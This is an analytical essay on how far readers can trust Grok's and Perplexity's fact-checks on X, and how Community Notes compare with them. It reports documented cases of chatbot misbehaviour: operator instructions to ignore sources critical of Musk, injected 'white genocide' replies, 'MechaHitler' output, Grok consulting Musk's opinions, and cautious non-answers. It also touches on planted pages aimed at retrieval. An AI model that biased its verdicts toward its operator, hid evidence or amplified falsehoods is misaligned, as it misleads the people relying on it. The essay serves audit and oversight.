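Grok and Perplexity disagree fairly often on X. *@Grok Is This True?* reports that they agreed on 52.6% of the posts both had rated. In 13.6% of cases one rated the post true and the other false, and in the remaining cases, about a third, their ratings differed less sharply. They agreed far more often in Wack and Warren's check, where Perplexity agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" verdicts, but those figures leave out posts Perplexity couldn't resolve. Counting those posts as failures to agree lowers the figures to 74.5% and 71%.

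Neither study shows how often the two chatbots make the same mistake. Measuring that requires questions with known answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random picks among the wrong answers would have matched only a third of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had made them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

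Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts the overlap in models' errors into a number of independent votes. If the errors of *k* models have an average correlation of *r*, the models count as about *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other, and found an average correlation of 0.39. By this formula, the nine count as about 2.2 votes, and two would count as 1.4. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation of 0.21 in a different panel, but a higher one among the most accurate models.

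Some measures exaggerate the problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and concludes that they behave like a single oracle with some noise. But Spiro defines error as forecast minus outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief.

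The study closest to the reader's situation, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, November 2026), gave four openly available models the same evidence on 300 real claims and asked for one of four verdicts. Two models from different families were both wrong on 124 claims, and on 115 of those they gave the same wrong verdict. However, many of these shared mistakes were probably excess caution. One of the two models answered "not enough information" on 59 of the 105 claims that the evidence supported. In one case, both declined to confirm that two named men had been jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque, because the evidence described the sentence without naming them. Two unhelpful replies like these would harm a reader less than two false confirmations.

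Pavlíček and colleagues also gave every model identical evidence, whereas Grok and Perplexity run their own searches and seem to find different things. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of chatbot conversations, Grok's answers cited posts on X more than three times as often as Wikipedia, while Perplexity used a wider and more encyclopedic range of sources. This should make their errors less alike, and *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) argues that a second model can help when the first keeps repeating something it made up.

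Asking a second chatbot helps less when a falsehood is already widespread online. In June 2025 a false rumour spread that flight-tracking data showed Chinese cargo planes carrying military aid to Iran. NewsGuard found that the X accounts of Grok and Perplexity confirmed it, and that six of 11 leading chatbots repeated it as fact. Perplexity's reply cited "multiple credible reports". A reader with two matching verdicts should check whether they rest on the same report, because the second adds little if they do.

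Asking the same chatbot again adds even less. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) describes a test in which models answered each question three times, with some randomness in their output. The median correlation between one model's repeated answers was 1.00, and taking the majority answer hardly reduced errors.

### Calibration and the Brier score

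A reader's beliefs are calibrated if the probability she gives to a set of claims matches the share of them that are true, whatever that probability is. For example, of the posts she gives an 80% chance of being true, 80% should be true. In symbols, P(claim is true | her belief is *p*) = *p* for every probability *p*.

Calibration isn't enough. If half of all questioned posts are true, a reader who gives each one 50% is perfectly calibrated but has learned nothing from the verdicts. The Brier score measures both her calibration and how well she tells true posts from false ones. It is the average squared difference between the probability she gave each post and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), so lower is better.

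Suppose Grok calls five posts true and is right about four. A reader who gave each post an 80% chance of being true has a squared error of 0.2² = 0.04 on each of the four and 0.8² = 0.64 on the fifth, for an average of 0.16. A reader who believed Grok completely has an error of 0 on the four and 1 on the fifth, for an average of 0.20. A reader who ignored Grok and stayed at 50% averages 0.25. In this example, believing Grok completely is better than ignoring it, but matching confidence to its accuracy is better still.

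Asking a chatbot how sure it is won't necessarily produce a calibrated number. In Spiro's test, three models had Brier scores between 0.16 and 0.18, better than the 0.25 for always answering 50% but much worse than the 0.084 of a human forecasting community. When a model put the chance of an event near 50%, the event usually happened less often than that. These were predictions about future events, so the models may be better calibrated on claims they can look up.

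A reader who trusts everything Grok says equally will be miscalibrated on most topics, even if that level of trust is right on average. Suppose a chatbot's "true" verdicts are right 95% of the time on sports results, 80% on politics and 50% on war footage, and a reader sees equal numbers of each. If she gives every "true" verdict the average, 75%, she looks calibrated overall but trusts the chatbot too little on sports and politics and far too much on war footage. Her expected Brier score (lower is better) is 0.1875, compared with 0.1525 for a reader who uses the right figure for each topic.

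These three rates are invented, but real performance also varies by subject. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which Forum AI asked four chatbots, including Grok, more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. This is a reason to trust chatbots less on elections than Grok's 95% score on multiple-choice news questions would suggest, although the share of wrong verdicts on election posts may be lower than 36%, since an answer can reach the right verdict and still get a date wrong.

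### Unknown error rates and replies that other people picked

Nobody has measured the current error rates of Grok's public account, so the reader has to work with a range. If the likelihood ratio of a "true" verdict is between 2 and 4.5, a 50% prior rises to between 67% and 82%, and a 10% prior to between 18% and 33%. An implausible claim remains improbable throughout that range, so the reader doesn't need the exact ratio to know that one "true" verdict isn't enough reason to believe it.

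Someone else also chose the question a bystander sees answered, and often chose which answer to pass on. Bobek and colleagues found that people who tagged Grok more than once used it for debate in 18.6% of their requests, compared with 10.3% for people who tagged it once. These repeat users also prompt more of the replies that bystanders see. Error rates measured on neutral questions may not hold for those replies.

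Sharing only one kind of verdict doesn't by itself make those verdicts less reliable. If users shared every "false" verdict and no "true" ones, regardless of whether the verdicts were right, each "false" verdict a bystander saw would be as reliable as before. But she would see a disproportionate number of them and might conclude that most posts on X are false.

A chatbot's verdict is much weaker evidence when someone can choose it from several answers about the same post. Suppose five users ask the 80/20 chatbot about one post, its answers are independent, and an opponent of the poster shares a screenshot if any answer is "false". If the post is true, there is still a 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67% chance of at least one "false" answer. If the post is false, at least one such answer is almost certain. The screenshot therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.67 for the post being true, and should lower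 a 50% prior only to 40%, whereas an unselected "false" verdict would lower it to 20%.

In practice, one chatbot's answers are far from independent, so a user choosing which one to share has less variety to pick from. But the answers do vary. Under Gavin Newsom's photographs, for example, one user shared a screenshot of an unfavourable reply. A bystander who sees such a screenshot can open the thread and check whether it is an exception, as it would be if four of the chatbot's five answers there confirmed the post.

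## Finding out who can change the chatbot's answers

An operator can change its chatbot's answers within hours, and a likelihood ratio measured before the change may no longer hold. Goldman lists an expert's interests among the clues to whether the expert can be trusted. Grok has no interests of its own, but Elon Musk, whose company runs it, takes a side in many of the disputes that people ask Grok to settle.

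### Where an answer can change

Grok's answers depend on the model's training, the operator's standing instructions, the sources its search returns, and what other people have put online for it to find. Outsiders can see less of the training than of the other three. In June 2025 Musk asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" to use in training Grok. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that the replies included the false claims that second-hand smoke exposure isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man. The public could read the replies but could not find out which, if any, went into the model. Outsiders can at most ask the old and new models the same questions and compare the answers.

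The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation. The operator can edit it without retraining the model, and a single sentence can change answers on many subjects. Some companies publish their prompts, and users can sometimes get a chatbot to recite its own, but neither proves the text is complete.

An outsider can learn more about the chatbot's search. Links show which pages it used, and Grok's private app has also displayed the searches it ran, but a public reply on X usually includes neither. Outsiders can also see planted material, since it has to be online to influence the chatbot. But if a chatbot repeats a falsehood without citing anything, nobody can tell from the answer alone whether the falsehood came from a propaganda site, an ordinary user's post or the model's training.

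### The ballot deadlines of 2024

The earliest well-documented case seems to have been a plain error. On 21 July 2024 Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race, and within hours Grok was telling users that the ballot deadline had passed in nine states, when it had not passed in any of them. The Minnesota Secretary of State (2024) and four colleagues from other states wrote to Musk on 5 August, complaining that Grok had repeated the error until 31 July. Only paying subscribers could use Grok at the time, but screenshots had reached millions of people.

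The officials asked X to direct voters to CanIVote.org, a site run by the states' own election officials, as OpenAI had already arranged for ChatGPT. *Elon Musk's X changes Grok chatbot* (Fernando, 2024) reported on 26 August that Grok now began its election answers with a line recommending a different official site, Vote.gov. X could evidently add a fixed sentence to every answer on a subject. But the sentence did not correct whatever the model wrote below it, and X added it more than a month after the false deadlines appeared.

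### Two changes that xAI blamed on employees

In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X and had it show its reasoning. The reasoning revealed an instruction to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, wrote that an employee had made the change thinking it would help, that Musk was not involved, and that the company had reversed it as soon as users pointed it out. Czopek's account doesn't establish how long the instruction had been in place. A bystander who read a Grok reply on that subject before users found the instruction would have seen an ordinary answer with some of the evidence missing.

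The next change was much easier to notice. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to questions about baseball, animals and taxes. When one user asked whether a report of a pitcher's pay was accurate, the answer didn't mention baseball. This lasted several hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI blamed an unauthorised modification that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic".

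Whoever made the change had bypassed the company's review process. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI responded by promising to publish its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, prevent employees from editing them without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

Users caught this change because the instruction also affected answers on unrelated topics. If it had affected only questions about South Africa, it might have lasted much longer. In the same week, Grok also questioned the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust, and The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI did not say whether the same change had caused this.

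### Sixteen hours in July 2025

Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added instructions to Grok's published prompt to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Fortune (2025) reported on 8 July that Grok had since told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and had cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. The same day, Grok's public account praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

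xAI's explanation, reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), blamed different instructions. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update had brought some discarded instructions back into the system that answers tags. They remained live for 16 hours, until the company switched the replies off. Its engineers then ran tests to find out which lines had done the damage. They identified one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, one that told it to reflect the tone and context of the post, and one that told it to reply like a human and be engaging. The effect was that Grok followed the earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones. xAI apologised, removed the old code and published the new prompt.

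An instruction to reflect the tone of a thread could also have made ordinary fact-checks favour the views of people already arguing there, and those errors would have attracted far less attention than praise for Hitler. At the rate Mei and colleagues measured later that year, Grok answers about 45,000 fact-checking requests in 16 hours.

People who read the published prompts, as xAI had invited them to do in May, could not have foreseen the problem. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison reports that the line about offending people appears nowhere in the history of those prompts, which the company copied to GitHub by hand. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from Senator Hickenlooper's office, members of Congress asked the company which of the safeguards promised in May it had put in place.

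### When Grok looked up its owner's opinion

A few days later users found a bias that no instruction had called for. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes a test that asked the new Grok 4 to say in one word which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. It searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". When another user tried the test, it searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok wrote a long comparison of both sides' arguments. Other users saw Grok search for Musk's views when asked about abortion and immigration, but not when asked about the best type of mango.

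Nothing in the prompt mentioned Musk's opinions. Willison guessed that the model searched for them by reasoning from the facts that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. xAI confirmed on 15 July that this was roughly what had happened, and added an instruction that answers must not stem from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) quotes a comment in the prompt that the company was also working on a fix to the model itself, which suggests that the habit came from training and that the new instruction only suppressed it. An audit of the prompt would therefore have found nothing wrong. The problem was obvious in the private app's search log, but readers of a public reply don't get that log. It is unclear how often the habit affected fact-checks, since these users had mostly asked for opinions.

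### The change nobody announced

*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina, 2026) reports a test of more than 25 model versions. The work began after Scarso, a historian and philosopher of science by affiliation, became curious about an exchange on X. A user had tagged Grok under a post about extending the Erasmus student exchange to North Africa and asked whether it was true. Grok's reply mentioned "native interests", and it later offered Frank Salter, an author popular on the far right, as a valid reference. The researchers asked each model version to rate a statement's scientific reliability from 0 to 100. The statement began with accepted ideas about altruism towards relatives, then claimed that migration erodes a population's genetic continuity, which mainstream evolutionary biology rejects.

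In late October 2025 Grok 4's web version gave ratings from 10 to 92, averaging 33. Between 8 and 11 November it gave ratings from 70 to 75. Through the API, the same model averaged about 25 in both periods. On 7 November Musk had reposted a claim that xAI had updated Grok's system prompts, but the researchers found no official announcement.

They treat this as a silent patch, which is reasonable, but a new prompt isn't the only possible explanation. The website may have begun sending questions to Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper and quicker version, under the old name. That model rated the statement at exactly 70 in all 20 of its API runs later that month. The difference doesn't matter to readers, because they could see neither kind of change.

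By February 2026 the results had changed again. Grok 4.1 Fast still averaged 75 through the API, but on the web it answered 0 in 13 of 15 runs. Scarso and colleagues interpret the zeros as a breakdown rather than a considered judgement, partly because one run gave 40 and then added a 0. Ratings from Claude, GPT and Gemini models also differed between the web and the API, by up to 27 points.

The study is a limited guide to Grok's fact-checks because it used a single disputed statement, asked for a number with no supporting explanation, and tested Grok's website rather than the account that replies when users tag it. Its control questions are at least as important as its main result. Every model rated a standard account of natural selection between 95 and 100 and a long-refuted theory of inheritance between 0 and 5, so an ordinary test of Grok's biology would have found nothing unusual in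 the same weeks that Grok was endorsing a racial theory.

Some odd answers don't involve a political change. In August 2026, users reported nonsensical replies from Grok, which The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) attributes to a technical glitch. Such answers pose little danger to readers, who can see that something is wrong.

### How far Grok leans

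A New York Times test provides the clearest evidence that the instructions moved Grok's politics. Reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, using the system prompts that xAI had published on different dates. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the finding that by 11 July 2025 the updates had moved the answers to more than half the questions to the right, especially on government and the economy. The answers to about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that a version for businesses without these instructions gave more neutral answers, much like those of ChatGPT or Gemini.

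Grok has also contradicted its owner. In June 2025 it told a user that right-wing political violence in America tends to be more deadly, as several studies have found. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. Under the instructions of 6 July, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. In another case, Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk* (2025) reports that Musk promised to "fix that by morning" and that the answer then changed to low fertility rates, a frequent concern of his. These contradictions show that Musk could not dictate every answer in advance, but they are poor evidence that Grok is independent of him, because the answers changed after he complained.

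Large samples of actual fact-checks give better evidence in Grok's favour. Renault and colleagues found that both Grok and Perplexity rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning ones. A chatbot whose operator had simply set it to favour Republicans would not do this. Grok could still be too lenient towards Republicans, and finding out would require comparing its errors on each party's posts. In Wack and Warren's check, Perplexity's model also agreed with most of Grok's true and false verdicts.

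A test from October 2026 seems to show the opposite. Convovo, a research and design studio, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 American races, three times each, and told them not to hedge. In the headline figures, which leave out refusals and independent candidates, Grok picked the Republican 92% of the time and GPT picked the Democrat 97% of the time. *AI也有政黨傾向？*, by the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), gives the full counts. Grok declined 375 of 1,437 times. When all answers are counted, including refusals, Grok named a Republican in 66% and GPT named a Democrat in 75%. With search switched off and the candidates listed, Grok declined all three times in 441 of the 479 races. Both companies' consumer apps declined to answer the original question.

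Search therefore seems to account for much of Grok's willingness to choose, although listing the candidates may have mattered too. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports a study's finding that a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the search results for 39% of Grok's answers, and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, appeared in 23%. But a question about whom to vote for is likely to bring up voter guides. In *Inside AI’s election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five models a more open question about each of the 35 Senate races every day for 18 days, and the news outlet Grok relied on most was the New York Times.

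A recommendation to vote for someone is also neither true nor false, so Convovo's figures can't be converted into an error rate for fact-checks. A Washington Post test found a milder lean on political questions. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions* reports that Grok gave more right-leaning answers than the other chatbots in the test but still presented left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones. Readers therefore have reason to expect a modest tilt in answers about most political posts, varying with the subject and the month, but no good reason to assume that Grok simply repeats Musk.

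### Planted pages and recycled answers

Propagandists could influence a chatbot's answers without the operator's help by publishing pages for it to find. NPR's test found state-backed falsehoods in some answers, but it doesn't establish that planted pages were the cause, because false stories also spread through ordinary users and careless news sites. To show that planted pages were the cause, researchers would need a record of what each chatbot retrieved, or a comparison of its answers with and without the suspect pages.

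Two tests suggest that propaganda has not taken over the chatbots' sources. The chatbots rejected most of the falsehoods in NPR's test, and the search failures in Stanford's test on BBC news showed no sign of sabotage. Planted pages probably do the most harm when no reliable source has written about a claim yet, which is often the case when a post is new.

Grok has an additional weakness because it searches X, where anyone can post. X turned up in 41% of its answers in Convovo's test. Grok's own past output can also mislead it. After the July 2025 incident, Grok 4 searched the web to answer a question about its surname and found the "MechaHitler" meme. The Grok 4 prompt reprinted in *Don't Change My View* has lines that seem meant to prevent this by instructing the model to reject Grok's vulgar earlier posts and to trust its own knowledge even when search results are about Grok.

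The operator also publishes a source of its own, Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by xAI's model. AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026, according to *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026). Wikipedia neutrally reports that Ohio's governor signed an abortion law, while Grokipedia introduces him as "a longstanding pro-life advocate". *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that Grokipedia's articles on members of Congress and the British Parliament tend to cite a smaller share of high-quality sources than Wikipedia's. If a reply from Grok cites Grokipedia, both the reply and the article come from xAI's model, so the reader should check the article's own references before counting it as a second source.

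### What an average hides

If a chatbot is right about 80% of ordinary posts but wrong about every post that concerns its owner, and those posts make up 2% of the total, its overall accuracy is 0.98 × 80%, or 78.4%. A test of 188 posts, the number in the latest study of Grok and fact-checkers, would include about four about the owner, too few for anyone to notice the pattern. Grok could therefore have good average accuracy and still give useless answers about Musk, his companies, his rivals and the causes he campaigns for.

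On those subjects, a verdict that goes against the operator's interest deserves more weight than one that serves it. Suppose, with invented rates, that the chatbot favours Musk's companies so strongly that it answers "false" to 80% of true accusations against them and 98% of untrue ones. A "false" verdict then has a likelihood ratio of 80 ÷ 98, or 0.82, and lowers a 50% prior that the accusation is true only to 45%. A "true" verdict has a ratio of 20 ÷ 2, or 10, and raises the same prior to 91%.

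### Published prompts and outside audits

The New York Times could measure the effect of xAI's instructions only because old versions of the published prompts were available. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) found that xAI regularly released the prompts for its products, including the account on X, and that Google DeepMind and Meta released none for theirs. If this is still true, readers of Meta AI's replies on Threads have no published prompts to consult, unlike Grok's readers.

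But xAI's record now seems out of date. In September 2026, the company's GitHub page, then named SpaceXAI, showed updates to other projects that month, but the prompts had last changed on 18 November 2025. xAI has released several new versions of Grok since then, so either it has used the same instructions for all of them, which seems unlikely, or it has stopped publishing the current ones. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports that researchers at Convovo also noticed additional instructions, invisible to the user, in some of their requests to Grok. xAI had earlier acknowledged inserting text of this kind into API requests. Readers could rely on the published prompts only if xAI updated them automatically whenever the live prompt changed and someone outside the company could confirm that the two matched. Even then, the prompts would not reveal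 habits that come from training, such as looking up Musk's opinions.

Audits of the answers can detect a change wherever it comes from, provided they run often enough. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models* (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) tested six companies' default consumer models, including Grok 4.3, using both disputed claims and neutral questions about voting. Neither design covers everything. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) had 160 people ask questions from their own accounts, and found that ChatGPT's answers leaned slightly towards each user's party when its memory was on, by about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. An audit from a fresh account would miss this shift.

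The most useful way to audit Grok's public replies would be for auditors to tag the account itself every few hours with the same set of questions, including several about Musk and his businesses, and publish the answers immediately. The operator might learn to recognise the questions, so the auditors would need to keep adding new ones. Such an audit could have detected the instructions of 7 July within hours, but it would not have helped people who read Grok's replies before the first results came in.

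## Weighing a chatbot's reply against a Community Note

A reader who distrusts a chatbot's operator can look for a correction that somebody else wrote. On X this is usually a Community Note, a short text under a post, labelled "Readers added context" and normally linking to a source. Volunteers called contributors write the notes and rate each other's, and X shows a note to everyone only if contributors who usually disagree find it helpful. The programme began as a pilot called Birdwatch in January 2021. By October 2025, according to Indicator, almost 1.3 million people had enrolled and more than 280,000 had written at least one note.

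### How X decides which notes to show

Contributors rate each proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). If X simply averaged the ratings, the side with more contributors could decide what everyone sees. X instead uses a model that predicts each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = average + rater leniency + note helpfulness + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The average is how favourably contributors rate notes in general, and leniency is how much more generous one rater is than the rest. The term in brackets is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides, so it accounts for approval that comes from shared views. Note helpfulness is the approval that the other terms don't explain.

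The Community Notes model estimates raters' viewpoints by finding which people tend to like the same notes, without any labels for who is left-wing or right-wing. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that X places all raters on a single line because a model with more dimensions might fit random patterns in the data.

*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) gives the current thresholds. To be shown, a note needs a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint score between −0.5 and 0.5. It must also meet other conditions, such as a minimum margin of helpful over unhelpful ratings. A note counts as not helpful if it scores −0.08 or lower, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). Notes in between have the status "needs more ratings", and the public doesn't see them.

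Suppose the average is 0.3 and 20 people of ordinary leniency (0) rate two notes. Ten are on the left, with a viewpoint of 0.5, and ten are on the right, with a viewpoint of −0.5.

| | Left raters | Right raters | Note helpfulness | Note viewpoint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First note | 10 of 10 say helpful | 0 of 10 say helpful | 0.2 | 1 | Hidden |
| Second note | 9 of 10 say helpful | 9 of 10 say helpful | 0.6 | 0 | Shown |

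For the first note, the model predicts 0.3 + 0 + 0.2 + (0.5 × 1) = 1 for raters on the left and 0.3 + 0 + 0.2 − (0.5 × 1) = 0 for raters on the right. These predictions match the actual ratings, and the note fails both tests. The second note gets the same average rating of 0.9 from each side, so viewpoint explains none of its rating, and the full difference of 0.6 between 0.3 and 0.9 is attributed to helpfulness.

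More support from the left would not help the first note. If another 70 people on the left rated it helpful, 80 of its 90 ratings (89%) would be favourable, almost the same share as for the second note. But its helpfulness score would still be about 0.2, because the model would attribute the extra approval to the raters' viewpoint.

The number of ratings matters too. Laprevotte calculates that the model treats each note as if it had already received about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. This reduces the second note's score to 0.6 × 20 ÷ (20 + 9), or 0.41, which only just passes. With ten ratings of the same quality it would score 0.32 and stay hidden.

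X recalculates the scores every hour. It briefly delays showing a successful note, and can change the note's status until two weeks after the contributor wrote it. Since late 2025, a second model can also approve notes with fewer ratings. Even so, X shows only about 9% of proposed notes.

Many of the rest are still waiting for ratings and have not been rejected. Laprevotte examined 529,847 such notes that met every main requirement except the 0.40 score. About a third would have passed if more people had rated them the same way. Of the notes in this group that were at least 180 days old, 44% received no further ratings after their first day from contributors whose ratings count.

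### What agreement across viewpoints is evidence of

Goldman's point that a guru's followers add nothing to the guru's word explains why this method is better than counting votes. Ten people on the left who dislike a senator might approve any note that criticises the senator, so the tenth approval adds little to the first. Approval from people who normally reject such notes is harder to explain by politics and more likely to reflect the note's quality.

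But contributors rate whether a note is helpful, not whether it is true, and they may approve a clear, politely worded note without opening its link. People on both sides can also believe the same falsehood, particularly when every news outlet has relied on the same mistaken report. The system also places contributors' viewpoints on a single line, but two contributors who disagree about American politics may share the same assumptions about, say, a border dispute in Asia.

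The method also hides true notes. If one side rejects a correction, however good its source, the ratings look like those of the first note in the example. Agreement between the sides is therefore much stronger evidence that a note is right than disagreement is that it is wrong.

Raters also have a reason to agree with each other. In September 2022 X began scoring contributors on whether their ratings matched a note's eventual outcome, and new contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares ratings before and after this change. The share of raters whose viewpoints placed them with the majority rose from 58.4% to 63.1%, and those who remained in the minority moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people who rated notes in both periods, the correlation between sharing a note's viewpoint and rating it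 helpful fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as minority contributors anticipating the majority's verdict. The figures also fit another explanation, that people began to judge notes less by party, as X intended. A before-and-after comparison without a group unaffected by the new rule can't distinguish between the two. But if contributors do guess what others will say, their agreement is weaker evidence, because some of them have become followers in Goldman's sense.

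Organised groups can also suppress a note. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a false post about Jacqueline Kennedy from an account called Shadow of Ezra. A note refuting it reached helpful status in about three hours. The account then asked the more than 160,000 subscribers of its Telegram channel to rate the note unhelpful, and after about a day the note lost its status. Researchers at the Tow Center, a journalism institute, found at least twenty other similar appeals from that channel and one other.

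### Grok and Community Notes on the same posts

Wack and Warren provide the best comparison of the two systems. They examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to check in January and February 2026, leaving out replies, which rarely get notes. When they collected the notes that October, contributors had written at least one on 15.6% of the posts, but X was showing notes on only 968 posts, or 3.3% of the sample. Grok had answered 30,390 questions about the sampled posts, roughly thirty answers for every post with a visible note.

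Grok was also far quicker. Its median answer took 59 seconds, while the median visible note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. Of the notes that X eventually showed, 82.7% were up within a day of that question. Only 55 of the 968 posts already had a visible note when someone first asked Grok about them. Someone who reads a disputed post in its first few hours will therefore often find a reply from Grok but no note.

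Much of the delay before X shows a Community Note probably comes from waiting for ratings, since contributors don't seem to be slow to write. On posts that received any note, the first draft came a median of half an hour after the first question to Grok, and in 45.5% of cases it came before the question. However, the note that X finally showed was not always the first draft.

Popular posts were more likely to have a note, but few had a visible one. Among the most-liked fifth of posts, 34.4% had a draft note and 6.2% had a visible note, compared with 1.2% and 0.1% among the least-liked fifth. Coverage also varied by subject, from 1.9% of posts about sports to 5.1% of posts about technology.

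Bobek and colleagues found a similar pattern a year earlier. They matched notes to 69,157 posts under which people had tagged Grok for any purpose between March and May 2025. Users had requested a note on 11.2% of these posts, and contributors had written one on 4.9%. Of the posts that people had asked Grok to verify, 2.2% ended up with a visible note. The median visible note appeared 21 hours after the post, about 15 hours later than the typical request to Grok for verification. In 85.7% of cases where X eventually showed a note, someone had already tagged Grok.

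The time between the question and the note was about half as long in the 2026 data. Notes may have started appearing sooner, but the two samples differ too much to be sure.

### Why no note ever confirms a post

A contributor who writes a note must classify the post as either potentially misleading or not misleading. X shows only notes that classify a post as potentially misleading, so the public will not see a note that confirms a true post, even if raters approve of it.

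Wack and Warren checked the scoring code that X publishes and found that both rules that can promote a note to public display apply only to notes that call the post misleading. The rules that reject notes also apply to notes that confirm the post. X stopped giving confirming notes any status in March 2022, explaining that raters often said the posts didn't need a note. It resumed assigning them statuses later that year, but never "helpful". Its documentation says it plans to allow this eventually.

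Contributors still wrote 2,981 notes confirming that posts in Wack and Warren's sample were accurate, more than a quarter of all the notes on those posts. Raters marked these notes helpful 60.6% of the time, compared with 50.0% for notes that called a post misleading. These are raw shares, so they don't show how many of the notes would have won agreement from raters with different viewpoints.

The rule matters because about half of the posts that people ask Grok about are probably true. A chatbot can tell a doubting reader that a post is right, but a true post can at best have no Community Note. The reader can't tell whether a note is missing because the post is true or, as is much more common, because the post is false but nobody wrote a note or too few people rated it.

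### How accurate notes are, and how far people trust them

The best-known accuracy figure for Community Notes comes from a 2024 study in the medical journal JAMA by Matthew Allen and colleagues. The study found that 97% of a set of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). Laprevotte gives the figure as 98% and adds that medical professionals judged the notes. Laprevotte also cites research in which notes and professional fact-checkers agreed far more often than they disagreed.

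The 97% isn't directly comparable with Grok's much lower rate of agreement with fact-checkers. Doctors largely agree about vaccines, and good sources on them are easy to find. A grader checking one short statement also has an easier task than two people who each rate a vague post. Grok answers nearly everything people ask it, while X shows a note only after enough people have approved it. A chatbot that answered only the 3 posts in 100 on which left and right already agreed would probably be very accurate too.

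People seem to trust notes more than the plain warning labels that platforms used before. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Chiara Drolsbach and colleagues in which notes tailored to a post increased trust compared with generic labels. Laprevotte attributes this largely to the notes explaining why a post is misleading. A chatbot's reply can also include an explanation, so the result doesn't show that people would trust a note more than a reply from Grok. The experiment also took place before AI began writing notes.

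Low coverage is a better-established weakness of Community Notes than inaccuracy. In October 2026 NewsGuard looked for X posts that made false claims about the US midterm elections and found that 93.1% of them had no Community Note. Only 13 had one, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) describes the 93.1% as a share of the posts sampled, which implies a sample of about 188. One false post said that New York and California had made it illegal for voters to show identification. Musk had promoted at least four of the false claims, and none of those posts had a note.

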